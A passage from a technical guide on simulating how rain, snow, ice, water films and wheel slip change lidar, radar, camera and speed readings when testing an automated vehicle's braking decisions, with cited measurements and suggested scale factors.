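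### Choosing the rain rate

The next table applies the lidar formula of Kilic and colleagues and the radar formula of Weihmayr and colleagues to four rain rates.

| Rain rate | Lidar attenuation | Radar attenuation | Lidar factor at 100 m | Radar factor at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/h | 3.5 dB/km | 3.1 dB/km | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 mm/h | 8.6 dB/km | 8.3 dB/km | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 25 mm/h | 11.4 dB/km | 11.4 dB/km | 0.59 | 0.59 |
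| 98 mm/h | 27.3 dB/km | 30.4 dB/km | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The tester should record the rain rate in mm/h, because papers use "light" and "heavy" differently. Zhang and colleagues call rain light below 4 mm/h and heavy above 25 mm/h. Weihmayr and colleagues describe 16 mm/h as heavy, but *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same rate in the same test hall as light.

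Rain rate alone doesn't determine attenuation, since many small drops and a few large ones can add up to the same rainfall. Kilic and colleagues put the error of their power law at up to 25%, so the lidar factor at 100 m and 25 mm/h could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an experiment that estimated the rain rate from lidar attenuation. The estimates differed by 55% from those of a disdrometer, an instrument that measures falling drops. An error of that size in the rain rate would widen that range to 0.50–0.73. It makes sense to run the test at both ends of such a range, since the decision may change between them.

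### Features that weaker echoes change

The braking classifier takes only distance and closing speed, so attenuation leaves the score at 1 as long as the sensor still detects the pedestrian at 30 m. If a tester mistakenly multiplied the distance by the echo factor for 25 mm/h (0.85 at 30 m), the pedestrian would move to 25.6 m and the score would rise to 1.9, so rain would appear to make the vehicle more cautious.

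A weaker echo takes just as long to return, so the average distance reading stays the same, but the readings scatter more widely. In the model that Kilic and colleagues use, the standard deviation of the distance is proportional to 1/√SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the echo keeps 59% of its power and the noise stays constant, the scatter grows by 30%, for example from 2 cm to 2.6 cm. This error is additive and negligible for a braking decision.

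Doppler speed also stays close to the true value, because attenuation weakens the echo without changing its frequency. Angle is less certain because radar calculates it from small differences between the signals at neighbouring antennas, and Yan and Bengtsson describe models in which rain shifts the wave's phase unevenly from one point to the next. The tester can imitate this by adding random errors to the angle.

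Scaling the number of lidar points on a pedestrian needs more care, because the number does not fall in proportion to the power of the returning pulses. The lidar records a point only if the returning pulse is strong enough. Kilic and colleagues calculate the weakest detectable pulse from the lidar's maximum range and discard every point whose pulse is weaker.

A lidar that can just detect a surface of 90% reflectivity at 200 m can detect dark clothing of 10% reflectivity up to 67 m away in clear air and up to 57 m away in rain of 25 mm/h. The rain therefore multiplies the number of points on a pedestrian in such clothing by 1 at 50 m and by 0 at 60 m. Real clothing varies in brightness and angle, so the points would vanish more gradually, but no constant factor describes the change. The tester should scale the strength of each point, delete the points that fall below the detection threshold,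 and count those that remain.

The same reasoning applies to radar. Its echo power falls with the fourth power of distance even in clear air, so a modest loss of power shortens the range only slightly. A radar that can just detect a pedestrian at 100 m in dry air could still detect one at about 90 m with attenuation of 10 dB/km. This loss is more likely to hide a pedestrian than a large vehicle. Srivastav and Mandal explain that a metal-bodied bus returns a strong echo while a pedestrian returns a weak one, so the pedestrian's echo has less margin above the detection threshold.

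### Raindrops as false returns

The tester has to add raindrop detections as separate points. The lidar model of Kilic and colleagues places drops at random positions in each beam and compares the strongest drop echo with the echo from the object. If the drop's echo is stronger, the lidar reports the drop instead of the object.

Most of these false points lie near the sensor, because the echo from a drop narrower than the beam falls with the fourth power of distance, whereas the echo from a larger object falls with the square. Suppose a drop 3 mm across reflects 2% of the light that hits it, and the beam widens by 3 mm per metre. The drop then returns a stronger echo than a pedestrian of 50% reflectivity at 30 m only if the drop is within about 2.5 m of the lidar.

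*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares two lidars on a real trip in heavy rain. The 905 nm model recorded scattered noise points and weaker returns, as the theory predicts. The other lidar's noise points formed clusters, so a check for isolated points could not reliably identify the rainy scans. Clustered noise is probably more dangerous for a classifier, because a cluster can resemble an object.

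For radar, Yan and Bengtsson give the ratio between the echo from an object and the echo from the rain around it. The ratio falls with the square of the distance, because the beam widens and takes in more drops. It is proportional to the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radio waves, so a pedestrian stands out less than a car. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulation in which echoes from heavy rain (100 mm/h) worsened the ratio of signal to interference for a pedestrian by only a single-digit amount.

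### Indoor measurements at 16 and 98 mm/h

Sezgin and colleagues measured the false returns in an indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, where sprinklers wet an area 50 m long and 4 m wide. They mounted a radar, a lidar and a camera on a fixed stand and drove a white compact SUV towards the stand from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. They repeated the drives in dry air, fog, and rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and also recorded the rain without the car.

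Rain alone produced radar detections up to about 5 m away at 16 mm/h and up to about 11 m at 98 mm/h. The heavier rain also produced more detections, with higher and more widely spread speeds. The radar still detected the car in every condition, though with the fewest points in the heavy rain.

On a moving vehicle, such detections could cause needless braking. A raindrop 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s has a closing speed of roughly 10 m/s, much like a person standing in the road. The braking classifier would give it a score of 6 and brake. Radar software usually rejects detections that appear only briefly, but the radar Weihmayr and colleagues used, which keeps only recurring detections, still returned more points than expected at distances up to 15 m in 98 mm/h rain.

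The lidar lost information about the car even at 16 mm/h. Its count of points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry air to about 8,000 in rain, a factor of 0.57. Attenuation cannot explain most of this loss, since a pulse keeps 78% of its power on a round trip to an object 20 m away, even at 98 mm/h. Sezgin and colleagues attribute the loss to puddles, which deflect the pulses away from the sensor. The factor of 0.57 therefore applies to the road surface and is little help in estimating the number of points on a pedestrian.

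Weihmayr and colleagues used the same hall to test pedestrian detection. They placed an adult dummy, turned as if crossing the road, at eight distances from 3 to 44 m. At each position, they recorded it for five seconds in dry air and at both rain rates. They counted the dummy as detected if the radar returned an average of at least one recurring point, or the lidar at least ten.

The positions were 5 or 6 m apart, so the experiment could only show which two positions a detection range fell between, and the hall was too short to measure any range beyond 44 m. At 44 m in rain of 98 mm/h, the formulas above predict that a radar echo keeps about 54% of its power and a lidar echo about 58%.

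For lidar, a model that included only attenuation came close to the measured range. Weihmayr and colleagues increased the rain attenuation by only 6% or 16% (the paper gives both values) to account for other effects, such as drops on the sensor. The radar model's error did not depend on the weather, so they corrected the radar equation and left the rain attenuation unchanged. The corrected models agreed well with the measurements, but those same measurements had been used to adjust them, so the agreement is less convincing than it would be with new rain measurements.

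A tester who reuses their range equations should check the units. With γ in dB/km and distance in metres, the printed exponent gives a 10 dB loss for an object at 100 m when attenuation is 10 dB/km, but the actual round-trip loss is only 2 dB.

Artificial rain has its own flaws. Weihmayr and colleagues found an irregular patch of rain 15 m from the sensors and left that position out of the calibration. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in a Japanese weather chamber in which most lidars recorded the water from the sprinklers as vertical cylinders. A false-return pattern copied from such a recording would represent the spray from the sprinklers rather than natural rain.

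### Brightness and contrast in camera images

Light reaches a camera after crossing the rain once. Some of the light from an object scatters out of the path, and some daylight scatters into it. The standard model for haze describes both effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, t is the share of light that arrives without scattering, A is the brightness of the scattered daylight, and I is the brightness the camera records. The haze-removal methods that Yan and Bengtsson review estimate t and A from an image to recover J.

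Suppose t is 0.6 and A is 200. A dark coat with a pixel value of 50 becomes 110, and a pale wall with a value of 220 becomes 212. The difference between them shrinks from 170 to 102, or 0.6 times the original. But the coat's value is multiplied by 2.2 and the wall's by 0.96, so no single factor reproduces both pixels. The tester should instead multiply every pixel at that distance by 0.6 and add 80.

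If the classifier takes contrast itself as a feature, the scale factor depends on how contrast is defined. In this example, the difference in brightness falls to 60% of its original value. Some software divides that difference by the sum of the two brightness values, and contrast defined this way falls to 50%, from 0.63 to 0.32.

The value of t also depends on distance. Raindrops are far larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of the 905 nm laser, so attenuation should be roughly the same for both. For a one-way path, t is 10^(−γd/10,000). At 25 mm/h, t is 0.92 at 30 m and 0.77 at 100 m. A value of 0.6 at 100 m would require about 70 mm/h, and Zhang and colleagues classify anything above 50 mm/h as violent rain.

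In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues measured the highest contrast across the whole image in daylight fog, although a tester using the model might expect the lowest. The model can produce this result because t varies within the image. If A is 200, a dark object near the camera stays at 50, while an equally dark object far away, with a t of 0.2, brightens to 170. The image as a whole gains contrast even though the distant object fades into its background. The tester should therefore measure contrast between an object and its immediate surroundings.

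Yan and Bengtsson apply this kind of steady contrast loss mainly to fog and haze. They describe rain as a changing disturbance, in which falling drops bend and scatter light, dim small areas and blur the edges of objects. Scaling and shifting the pixels reproduces the grey veil of distant rain but not the streaks. A single value of A for the whole image is also unrealistic at night, when light from the vehicle's headlamps can scatter back into the camera.

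### The Michigan State result

In 2018, researchers at Michigan State University reported that rain reduced camera performance. They varied drop size and concentration, added wind, and ran object-detection algorithms on the results. The algorithms missed up to 20% of objects at 10% of the worst rain intensity and up to 40% at 30% intensity, according to The Truth About Cars' *Michigan Testing Shows Fairly Innocuous Weather Baffles Self-driving Car Systems*, which relays a report by Automotive News.

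These numbers cannot serve as scale factors because they describe the algorithm's output, and a scale factor applies to its input. The intensity scale also runs from clear weather to "a blinding rainstorm" without giving a rate in mm/h.

Newer measurements by Sezgin and colleagues are less alarming for daylight. They ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on camera images of a single white car less than 20 m away. In daylight, the detector's confidence that it saw the car was similar in rain and in dry air, and dropped sharply only in fog. At night it often missed the car. This was an easy test, so it doesn't refute the Michigan result for distant pedestrians, but it does suggest that rain in the air isn't the main problem for a camera at short range.

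### Water on the sensor

Water on the glass is probably worse than rain in the air. Sezgin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an older version of the same detector performed worse as raindrops built up on the windscreen. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single drop on the lens can disable a camera.

A drop distorts or hides one part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged, so the tester needs a map of factors. The doctoral thesis *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions* (Vargas Rivero, 2024) describes a method that divides a camera image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and labels each tile clean, transparent or opaque. The tester could give clean tiles a factor of 1, opaque tiles 0 and transparent tiles a value in between. For the reference camera in the first section, a pedestrian at 30 m is about 80 pixels tall and 24 wide, so one opaque tile could hide most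 of the pedestrian. Drops also act as small lenses that blur and displace what lies behind them. To reproduce this effect, the tester has to render the shape of the drops.

On a lidar window, a simple factor works better. Zhang and colleagues report that drops on the window remove between 25% of the signal, when one drop covers about half the aperture, and 50%, when the drops are small. This loss is the same for near and far objects, so it multiplies the loss in the air:

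s = s_w · 10^(−γd/5,000)

The factor s_w for the wet window is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the reported losses are for one pass through the window, the tester has to square s_w, because the pulse passes through it twice.

With s_w at 0.5 and rain of 25 mm/h, the combined factor is 0.43 at 30 m and 0.30 at 100 m. The wet window removes as much power as the rain does for an object 130 m away. Most pedestrians that matter to a braking decision are closer than that, so the water on the sensor weakens their lidar signal more than the rain in the air does. Fine condensation can weaken it even more, and Zhang and colleagues report losses above 50%.

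A water film on a radome absorbs part of the radar signal, and its surface reflects another part, which interferes with the reflection from the radome itself. Vargas Rivero notes that most researchers describe the whole film with one thickness, from which they calculate how much of the signal passes through at the radar's frequency. This gives one factor for all distances. The tester can also measure this factor by recording a fixed metal reflector with the radome dry and then wet.

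A film of water on the radar cover can weaken the signal. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, report that the water can also focus the beam in unwanted ways, whereas a layer of ice has no such effect. A change in focus alters echo strength by an amount that varies with direction, so a scale factor measured straight ahead may be wrong for a pedestrian at the kerb.

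### Spray from other vehicles

Tyres throw up clouds of water behind a vehicle, and can do so even after the rain has stopped. Lidar often detects such a cloud as an object, so the tester also has to insert the cloud's false points into the recording.

Vargas Rivero built a simulation of the spray that vehicles throw up from wet roads. Each simulated particle stands for a group of drops dense enough to trigger a lidar detection, which keeps the number of particles low enough to run in real time. To check the model, he recorded real spray with a lidar on a car following another vehicle and measured the depth of water on the road. The positions of the simulated and real detections correlated at 0.5 to 0.73, enough to place the cloud roughly but not to predict individual points. He also added simulated objects to recordings of real spray and used the combined scenes to train a classifier that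 finds solid objects inside the cloud, because collecting such scenes on the road would be dangerous.

The evidence that spray affects radar is mixed. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a handbook that lists spray as a possible cause of false detections, but also a 1998 trial in which the drops were mostly too small to return an echo or noticeably weaken the signal. They suspect the result depends on water depth and the shape of the tyres and vehicle body. A tester can reasonably start by simulating spray for lidar, and add it for radar only if recordings from the vehicle's own radar show it.

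### Suggested factors for rain

These values are for rain of 25 mm/h. The factors for air and for a wet window or radome multiply each other.

| Feature | Suggested change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echo power, air | 0.85–0.87 at 30 m, 0.59–0.63 at 100 m | Weihmayr and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Lidar echo power, air | 0.85 at 30 m, 0.59 at 100 m (range 0.50–0.73) | Kilic and colleagues; *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* |
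| Lidar echo power, wet window | 0.5–0.75 at every distance | Zhang and colleagues |
| Radar echo power, wet radome | One factor for all distances, measured on the vehicle | Vargas Rivero |
| Lidar points on a pedestrian | Scale each point's strength, delete those below the threshold, then count | Kilic and colleagues |
| Lidar points on the road | 0.57 (indoor rain, within 20 m) | Sezgin and colleagues |
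| Pixel brightness | Multiply by t and add A(1 − t), with t = 0.92 at 30 m and 0.77 at 100 m | Haze model with the attenuation from Kilic and colleagues |
| Lidar distance | 1, with random scatter up to 30% wider at 100 m | Kilic and colleagues |
| Doppler speed | 1 | Attenuation does not change frequency |
| False returns | Insert points: radar up to 5 m away at 16 mm/h and 11 m at 98 mm/h | Sezgin and colleagues |

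## Setting scale factors for snow and ice on the sensors

Snow in the air weakens sensor signals and causes false returns. Snow on the road hides lane markings and changes the shape of kerbs and parked cars. Snow or ice on a sensor blocks part or all of its signal. A scale factor can simulate radar loss from snow in the air and an even layer on a sensor, but most of the other effects require the tester to add, delete or replace data.

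### Signal loss in falling snow

Zhang and colleagues estimated that snow falling at 10 mm/h attenuates a 77 GHz radar signal by about 6 dB/km. They derived this value from another group's experiments and judged it plausible given the data for rain. The radar formula that Weihmayr and colleagues use also gives about 6 dB/km for rain falling at the same rate.

The value is probably too high for dry snow. Scholtes and Eckstein report that ice affects radar less than water does, so the effect of snow depends on its water content. Norouziari, Marchetti and colleagues (2018), in *Low-THz wave snow attenuation*, also found that wet snow weakened a 300 GHz signal more than dry snow falling at the same rate. Their measurements can't determine the value at 77 GHz, though, because snow affects the two frequencies differently. Norouzian, Hoare and colleagues (2019), in *Next Generation, Low-THz Automotive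 Radar*, put the difference at up to 3 dB over 300 m, or 10 dB/km, which is more than the 6 dB/km in question.

A rate of 10 mm/h is also extreme, because snowfall rates usually refer to the depth of the melted water. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) gives 0 to 2.5 mm/h as the typical range. With the decibel conversion used for rain, 6 dB/km at 10 mm/h gives an echo factor of 0.92 at 30 m and 0.76 at 100 m. If attenuation is proportional to the snowfall rate, the factors at 2.5 mm/h are 0.98 and 0.93. Falling snow is therefore unlikely to hide a nearby pedestrian from radar.

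Lidar loses much more power in snow. Zhang and colleagues put visibility below 0.1 km in snow of 10 mm/h. At that visibility, the fog formula that Weihmayr and colleagues use (17 divided by the visibility in kilometres) gives an attenuation of at least 170 dB/km, so an echo from 30 m keeps less than 10% of its power. At a visibility of 1 km, the scale factor for echo power is 0.79 at 30 m and 0.46 at 100 m. The fog formula gives a reasonable first estimate for snow because snowflakes should weaken visible light and a 905 nm laser about equally.

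These lidar factors are averages over many pulses. An individual pulse may miss every flake or lose most of its light to one.

### How a snowflake becomes a lidar point

Hahner and colleagues start with a lidar recording from clear weather and add snow in four steps:

1. For each of the lidar's laser layers, the program scatters flakes at random in a flat plane around the sensor. The flakes are opaque spheres that reflect 90% of the light, and the snowfall rate determines their number.
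2. For each recorded point, the program finds the flakes inside the laser beam, which widens by 3 mm per metre. Each flake blocks a share of the beam's opening angle, and only the remaining light reaches the object.
3. The program calculates an echo for each flake and for the object. The strength of an echo is proportional to reflectivity × share of the beam ÷ distance².
4. The program adds the echoes together and finds the highest peak. If the peak comes from a flake, the program moves the point to the flake's distance and the object's point is lost. If it comes from the object, the point stays where it was but becomes weaker.

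The next table applies this to a flake 5 mm across, in front of a pedestrian who is 30 m away and reflects 50% of the light.

| Distance to flake | Width of beam there | Share blocked | Flake's echo relative to pedestrian's | Lidar reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 15 mm | 33% | 32 times as strong | 5 m |
| 10 m | 30 mm | 17% | 3.2 times as strong | 10 m |
| 20 m | 60 mm | 8% | 0.37 times as strong | 30 m, at 92% strength |

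A flake at 5 m changes a 30 m reading to 5 m, a distance factor of 0.17. The next beam may hit no flake and keep a factor of 1.

The flat plane probably makes the simulated flakes too prominent. A real beam has a roughly round cross-section, so at 10 m the flake would cover 1/36 of the beam's area instead of 1/6 of its angle, and the pedestrian's echo would be about twice as strong as the flake's. With these values, a flake could displace the pedestrian's point at distances up to about 14 m in the simulation, but only up to about 8 m with a round beam. The smaller, less reflective raindrop in the earlier example could do so only within 2.5 m.

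The result also depends on which echo the lidar is set to report. Zhang and colleagues note that many lidars can report either the strongest echo or the last one. In the last-echo setting, a pedestrian behind a snowflake still produces a point if enough light gets through. The tester should simulate the setting the vehicle uses.

### Adding and deleting points

If snowflakes displace 15 of the 150 lidar points on a pedestrian at 30 m, multiplying the point count by 0.9 reproduces the loss but doesn't create the 15 false points that appear between the car and the pedestrian. Multiplying the strength of every echo by 0.9 would hardly change the count, because most echoes are strong enough to still be detected after a 10% loss.

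The tester therefore has to delete the 15 points, insert 15 at the flakes' distances, and weaken the points that flakes only partly block. The tester should not also apply the average lidar factor, since the blocked shares already account for the loss.

Hahner and colleagues' test data give a rough guide to how many false points to insert. They ran a snow filter on real recordings and counted the points it removed from a box 10 m long, 2 m wide and 2 m high in front of the car. They classed snowfall in a recording as light if the filter removed 10 to 79 points and heavy if it removed 80 or more. These counts apply to one 64-layer lidar and include some valid points that the filter removed by mistake.

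The same study gives some evidence that modelling individual flakes is worthwhile. Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on clear-weather recordings, adding simulated snow to every tenth one, and tested them on real snow. In heavy snow, the full simulation raised average precision for cars, a score that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The best detector improved from 39.7 to 41.8. When trained without simulated snow, it scored 45.4 in clear weather. Training with the simulation by Kilic and colleagues, which weakens every echo according to distance, lowered the heavy-snow scores of five of the seven detectors.

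However, better training results don't prove that the simulated points are in the right places. In *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) warn that realism is hard to assess and that researchers often call a simulation realistic because it improves detection in real weather. Their survey also covers simpler methods, such as one that divides the beam into many thin rays and adds a false point if enough of them hit a particle. For a flip-rate test, the tester should compare the distances of the simulated false points with those in a real snow recording from the same lidar.

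The tester has to insert the points before any snow filter in the vehicle's software. *Evaluating Weather's Effects on the Accuracy of Automated Vehicles* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2022) describes such a filter, which researchers developed after snowflakes reflected the laser in their road tests. In Hahner and colleagues' experiment, however, filtering lowered the best detector's heavy-snow score from 39.7 to 38.6 because it removed valid points along with the snow.

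Snow can also erase whole regions of the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow thrown up by a leading car and by the test car left gaps in front of and behind the test car. Snowfall often wets the road, and Hahner and colleagues identify wet roads as the main cause of missing points on the road surface. Their program weakens the road's echoes according to the depth of the water and deletes those that fall below the sensor's noise level.

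Zhang and colleagues report that heavy snow makes the brightness of camera images fluctuate and obscures the edges of objects. A scale factor that changes from frame to frame can imitate the fluctuation, but the tester has to draw snowflakes onto the image to obscure the edges.

### Track tests in Ohio

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) reports on US government tests of five production car models on a closed track in East Liberty, Ohio. All had Level 2 automation, in which the car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. According to *New Test Results*, a conference paper on the project, the team tested three models in 2018 and two in the second test period.

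The March 2018 tests covered ice on the sensors, rain, blowing snow and sun glare. The January 2019 tests covered falling and blowing snow, full and patchy snow on the lane lines, snow on the sensors, salt brine on the windscreen in front of the camera, and glare. In both periods, the cars kept their lane on straight and curved roads and followed a lead vehicle travelling at 20 or 30 mph. In 2018, they also followed a lead vehicle through simulated stop-and-go traffic.

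| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Light falling or blowing snow | No effect on lane keeping or following |
| Snow on the road | Better performance with full cover than with patchy cover |
| Ice on the camera | No car could keep its lane |
| Ice on the radar | No car could measure the distance to objects or follow another vehicle, though one still managed low-speed following with a clear camera |
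| Slush on part of a heated radar | Impaired adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead |

The good results in falling snow say little about lidar, because the tests concerned systems that rely mainly on cameras and radar.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), a summary of the same tests, describes two opposite errors in falling water. Some cars braked, sometimes very hard, as if the water were an object. Others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. Both errors were usually brief. Snow could cause either one, so the tester should count false braking and missed braking separately.

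### Lane markings, kerbs and parked cars

An even, thin layer of snow reduces the contrast of a lane marking by a simple factor. Suppose the paint has a brightness of 200, the asphalt 80 and snow 230. If snow covers a share c of both surfaces, a pixel of brightness x becomes

(1 − c)·x + 230c

The difference between paint and asphalt is then 120(1 − c). With half the surface covered, the paint has a brightness of 215 and the asphalt 155, so the difference halves to 60.

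Patchy snow also creates new edges where it borders bare asphalt. The difference there is 150, compared with 120 between clean paint and asphalt. Rajamani reports in *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads* that snow stays on lane markings longer than in the tyre paths. The tyre paths therefore have bright edges that run along the road much as lane lines do.

This may explain why the cars in Ohio did worse in patchy snow than under full cover. One car needed both lane lines, and another could use one line and a seam in the road. A third needed only a single line or contrast edge, so it could, in principle, follow the edge of a tyre path. Reducing the contrast of the real marking would not expose this error, so the tester should also paste snow edges from real winter images into the test images.

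The amount of snow that causes failure also varies by car. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, one car lost the lane line under very little snow. A single contrast factor is therefore a poor test, so it makes sense to start at 1 and lower the factor in small steps.

Rajamani explains that a car with lidar and a detailed digital map can find its position in the lane even when snow hides the markings. The Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* summarises later track tests, from early 2021, of a production car that relied on cameras and an experimental car that used lidar and a map. The production car followed a pile of snow into the next lane. The experimental car performed better overall, but it sometimes lost track of its position and wrongly calculated that it was far off its path.

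Snow settles on top of objects or fills in around them, so the error is usually additive. A layer 10 cm deep raises the roof of a car from 1.5 m to 1.6 m, a factor of 1.07, and that of a van from 2.5 m to 2.6 m, a factor of 1.04. In the gutter, the same depth leaves 2 cm of a 12 cm kerb exposed, a factor of 0.17. The tester should therefore add or subtract the snow depth instead of scaling heights. Thick winter clothing also changes the shape of pedestrians, and Rajamani lists it among the things that can make them harder to recognise.

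### Even films and partial patches

An even film of snow or ice on a sensor needs only one scale factor for all distances, as does water on a lidar window or radome. The tester multiplies every echo strength or pixel brightness by this factor. Lidar and radar signals cross the film twice, so the tester squares the factor for those sensors if it describes the loss from one pass.

Layer or instance normalisation can cancel a factor shared by all features, so a network that uses it may be unaffected by an even film yet fail when a patch covers part of the image. To simulate a patch, the tester can use the tile map described for raindrops and set the factor to 0 for covered tiles. Zhang and colleagues note that slush can refreeze into such a patch on a camera lens, and ice build-up blocked the lidar in the Minnesota tests.

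If a patch hides the pedestrian completely, the distance is missing, and multiplying it by zero would wrongly place the pedestrian at the bumper. With a distance of 0 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the braking classifier's score would be 7 and the vehicle would brake. If the software instead fills in a maximum range of 200 m, the score is −33 and the vehicle does not brake. If it keeps the last valid reading, the score doesn't change at first, but the reading becomes less accurate as the vehicle approaches. The tester has to find out how the software handles missing values and reproduce that behavior.

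### Wet snow within seconds

Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving*, a presentation from Lund University in Sweden, describes recordings made at moderate speed on a wet road. Wet, sticky snow built up fast enough to visibly degrade the lidar point cloud and the camera image within 8.5 seconds, while the radar degraded more gradually. The recordings are part of ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in bad weather that presented its results in August 2026, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026).

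A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 85 m in that time, so the sensors can be clear when a pedestrian first comes into range and blocked before the car arrives. A test on single frames with a fixed factor would miss this change. The tester should take a continuous recording and lower the factor from frame to frame. For example, if the lidar loses 90% of its echo power in 8.5 seconds at a constant rate in decibels, the factor after t seconds is

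s(t) = 10^(−t/8.5)

It falls to 0.58 after two seconds and 0.34 after four. The 90% is an assumption that the tester should replace with a measurement from the vehicle. Aksoy's team recorded snow on a flat shield and estimated the covered share from a marked area. The tester could measure how fast the blocked area grows by placing a similar shield next to the vehicle's own sensor.

### Does ice block radar?

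Scholtes and Eckstein, citing a 2006 conference paper, report that an ice cover has no impact on radar, but in the Ohio tests, any ice on the radar stopped the cars from measuring distances. Both findings can be correct, because ice has very different effects when it is dry and when it is melting, and because the Ohio tests measured how the whole car performed.

Norouzian and colleagues calculate that 1 mm of ice on the radome weakens a 77 GHz radar signal by only 0.4 dB on the round trip. They cite a loss of 30 dB for an even film of water less than half a millimetre thick. The table converts their values into echo factors and gives the new detection range for a radar that can detect a pedestrian at up to 100 m with a clean radome.

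| Layer on the radome | Round-trip loss | Echo factor | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, 1 mm | 0.4 dB | 0.91 | 98 m |
| Salt water, under 0.5 mm | 23 dB | 0.005 | 26 m |
| Pure water, under 0.5 mm | 30 dB | 0.001 | 18 m |

At 10 m/s, the braking classifier brakes for anyone nearer than 35 m. With the film of pure water, the radar would not detect the pedestrian until they were 18 m away.

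Thickness alone is unlikely to explain the failures in Ohio. If the loss is proportional to thickness, even 1 cm of clean, dry ice causes a loss of only 4 dB and leaves a range of 79 m. The ice on the cars was more likely wet. The ice tests took place in mid-March, and Neumeister and Pape mention that one car had trouble with water left on its camera. Their finding that a little slush on a heated radar impaired cruise control also suggests water, since a heater melts snow.

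Norouzian and colleagues' values describe how much signal passes through a layer, while the Ohio tests recorded whether the car could still follow another vehicle. A car may switch off cruise control when its software classifies the radar as blocked, even if some signal still gets through. The car that could follow at low speed with an iced radar had a clear windscreen camera, which may have provided the information it needed.

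For ice that stays dry in steady frost, the tester can therefore use a radar factor close to 1. For slush, wet snow or melting ice, the factor could be as low as 0.001. The low value is a worst case, because Norouzian and colleagues note that water on a radome usually forms separate droplets, which weaken the signal less than an even film. They report a 4 dB loss for droplets covering 20% of the surface, though at 150 GHz. Ice can block a camera whether it is wet or dry, so these factors don't apply to cameras.

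A melting layer needs a factor that changes over time. A 1 mm layer of ice starts with a radar factor of 0.91. When about half of it has melted, the water could form an even film deep enough to lower the factor to 0.001. Once the ice and water have gone, the factor returns to 1. Testing only the first and last values would make the ice seem harmless.

### Suggested factors for snow and ice

As with rain, the factors for the air and for a layer on the sensor multiply each other.

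| Feature | Suggested change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echo power, snow of 10 mm/h | 0.92 at 30 m, 0.76 at 100 m; closer to 1 in dry or lighter snow | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lidar echo power, visibility of 1 km | 0.79 at 30 m, 0.46 at 100 m on average; omit when simulating individual flakes | Fog formula from Weihmayr and colleagues |
| Lidar points, heavy snow | Move points to the flakes' distances, with at least 80 false points in a box of 10 × 2 × 2 m ahead | Hahner and colleagues |
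| Lane-marking contrast, thin even snow | 1 − c, where c is the share covered | Brightness formula above |
| Lane markings, patchy snow | Insert snow edges from real images | Neumeister and Pape; Rajamani |
| Height of kerbs and parked cars | Add or subtract the snow depth | Geometry |
| Radar echo power, 1 mm of dry ice | 0.91 at every distance | Norouzian and colleagues |
| Radar echo power, melting ice | From 0.91 down to as little as 0.001, then up to 1 | Norouzian and colleagues |
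| Camera and lidar, wet snow on the sensor | 0 in covered areas, which grow within about 8.5 seconds | Aksoy |

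## How slippery roads distort speed readings and stopping distances

On a slippery road, a wheel can spin or lock and give the software the wrong speed. A scale factor describes this measurement error well. The vehicle also needs more distance to stop, so the usual braking decision can be wrong even when every reading is right. A tester has to simulate the two effects separately, because only the longer stopping distance changes the correct decision.

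### The factor for a slipping wheel

A car can calculate its speed by multiplying a wheel's rotation speed ω by the wheel's radius r. The result matches the true speed v only while the tyre grips. Under power on ice, the wheel turns faster than the car moves. *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) defines slip as i = 1 − v/(rω), which gives a scale factor of

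s = rω/v = 1/(1 − i)

At 10% slip the factor is 1.11, so a car travelling at 10 m/s reads 11.1 m/s.

Some papers define slip differently. *AMZ Driverless* (2019), which describes a self-driving race car, divides the speed difference by the true speed instead of the wheel speed, so the factor is 1 plus the slip. The car's wheels slip by up to 30% when it accelerates hard. That corresponds to a factor of 1.30, but putting the same 30% into the formula above would give 1.43.

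During braking, the wheels turn more slowly than the car's speed would require, and this shortfall is called slip. At 20% slip, the speed measured from the wheels is the true speed multiplied by 0.8, and if the wheels lock, the factor is 0. According to *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance* (Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues, 2020), tyres usually grip best at 15 to 25% slip, and anti-lock brakes control the slip to keep the wheels from locking. If the brakes hold slip in that range during an emergency stop, the measured speed is only 75 to 85% of the true speed.

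Wheel slip could make the braking classifier release the brakes. Suppose the software assumes that the pedestrian is standing still and uses the wheel speed as the closing speed. At 10 m/s and 30 m the score is 1, and a 10% slip under power harmlessly raises it to 1.7. But when the car brakes with 20% slip, the speed reading drops to 8 m/s and the score to −0.2. Unless other software holds the brakes on, the classifier releases them, the wheels regain their grip, and the classifier brakes again. A tester who uses only recordings of cars that are not braking would miss this fault.

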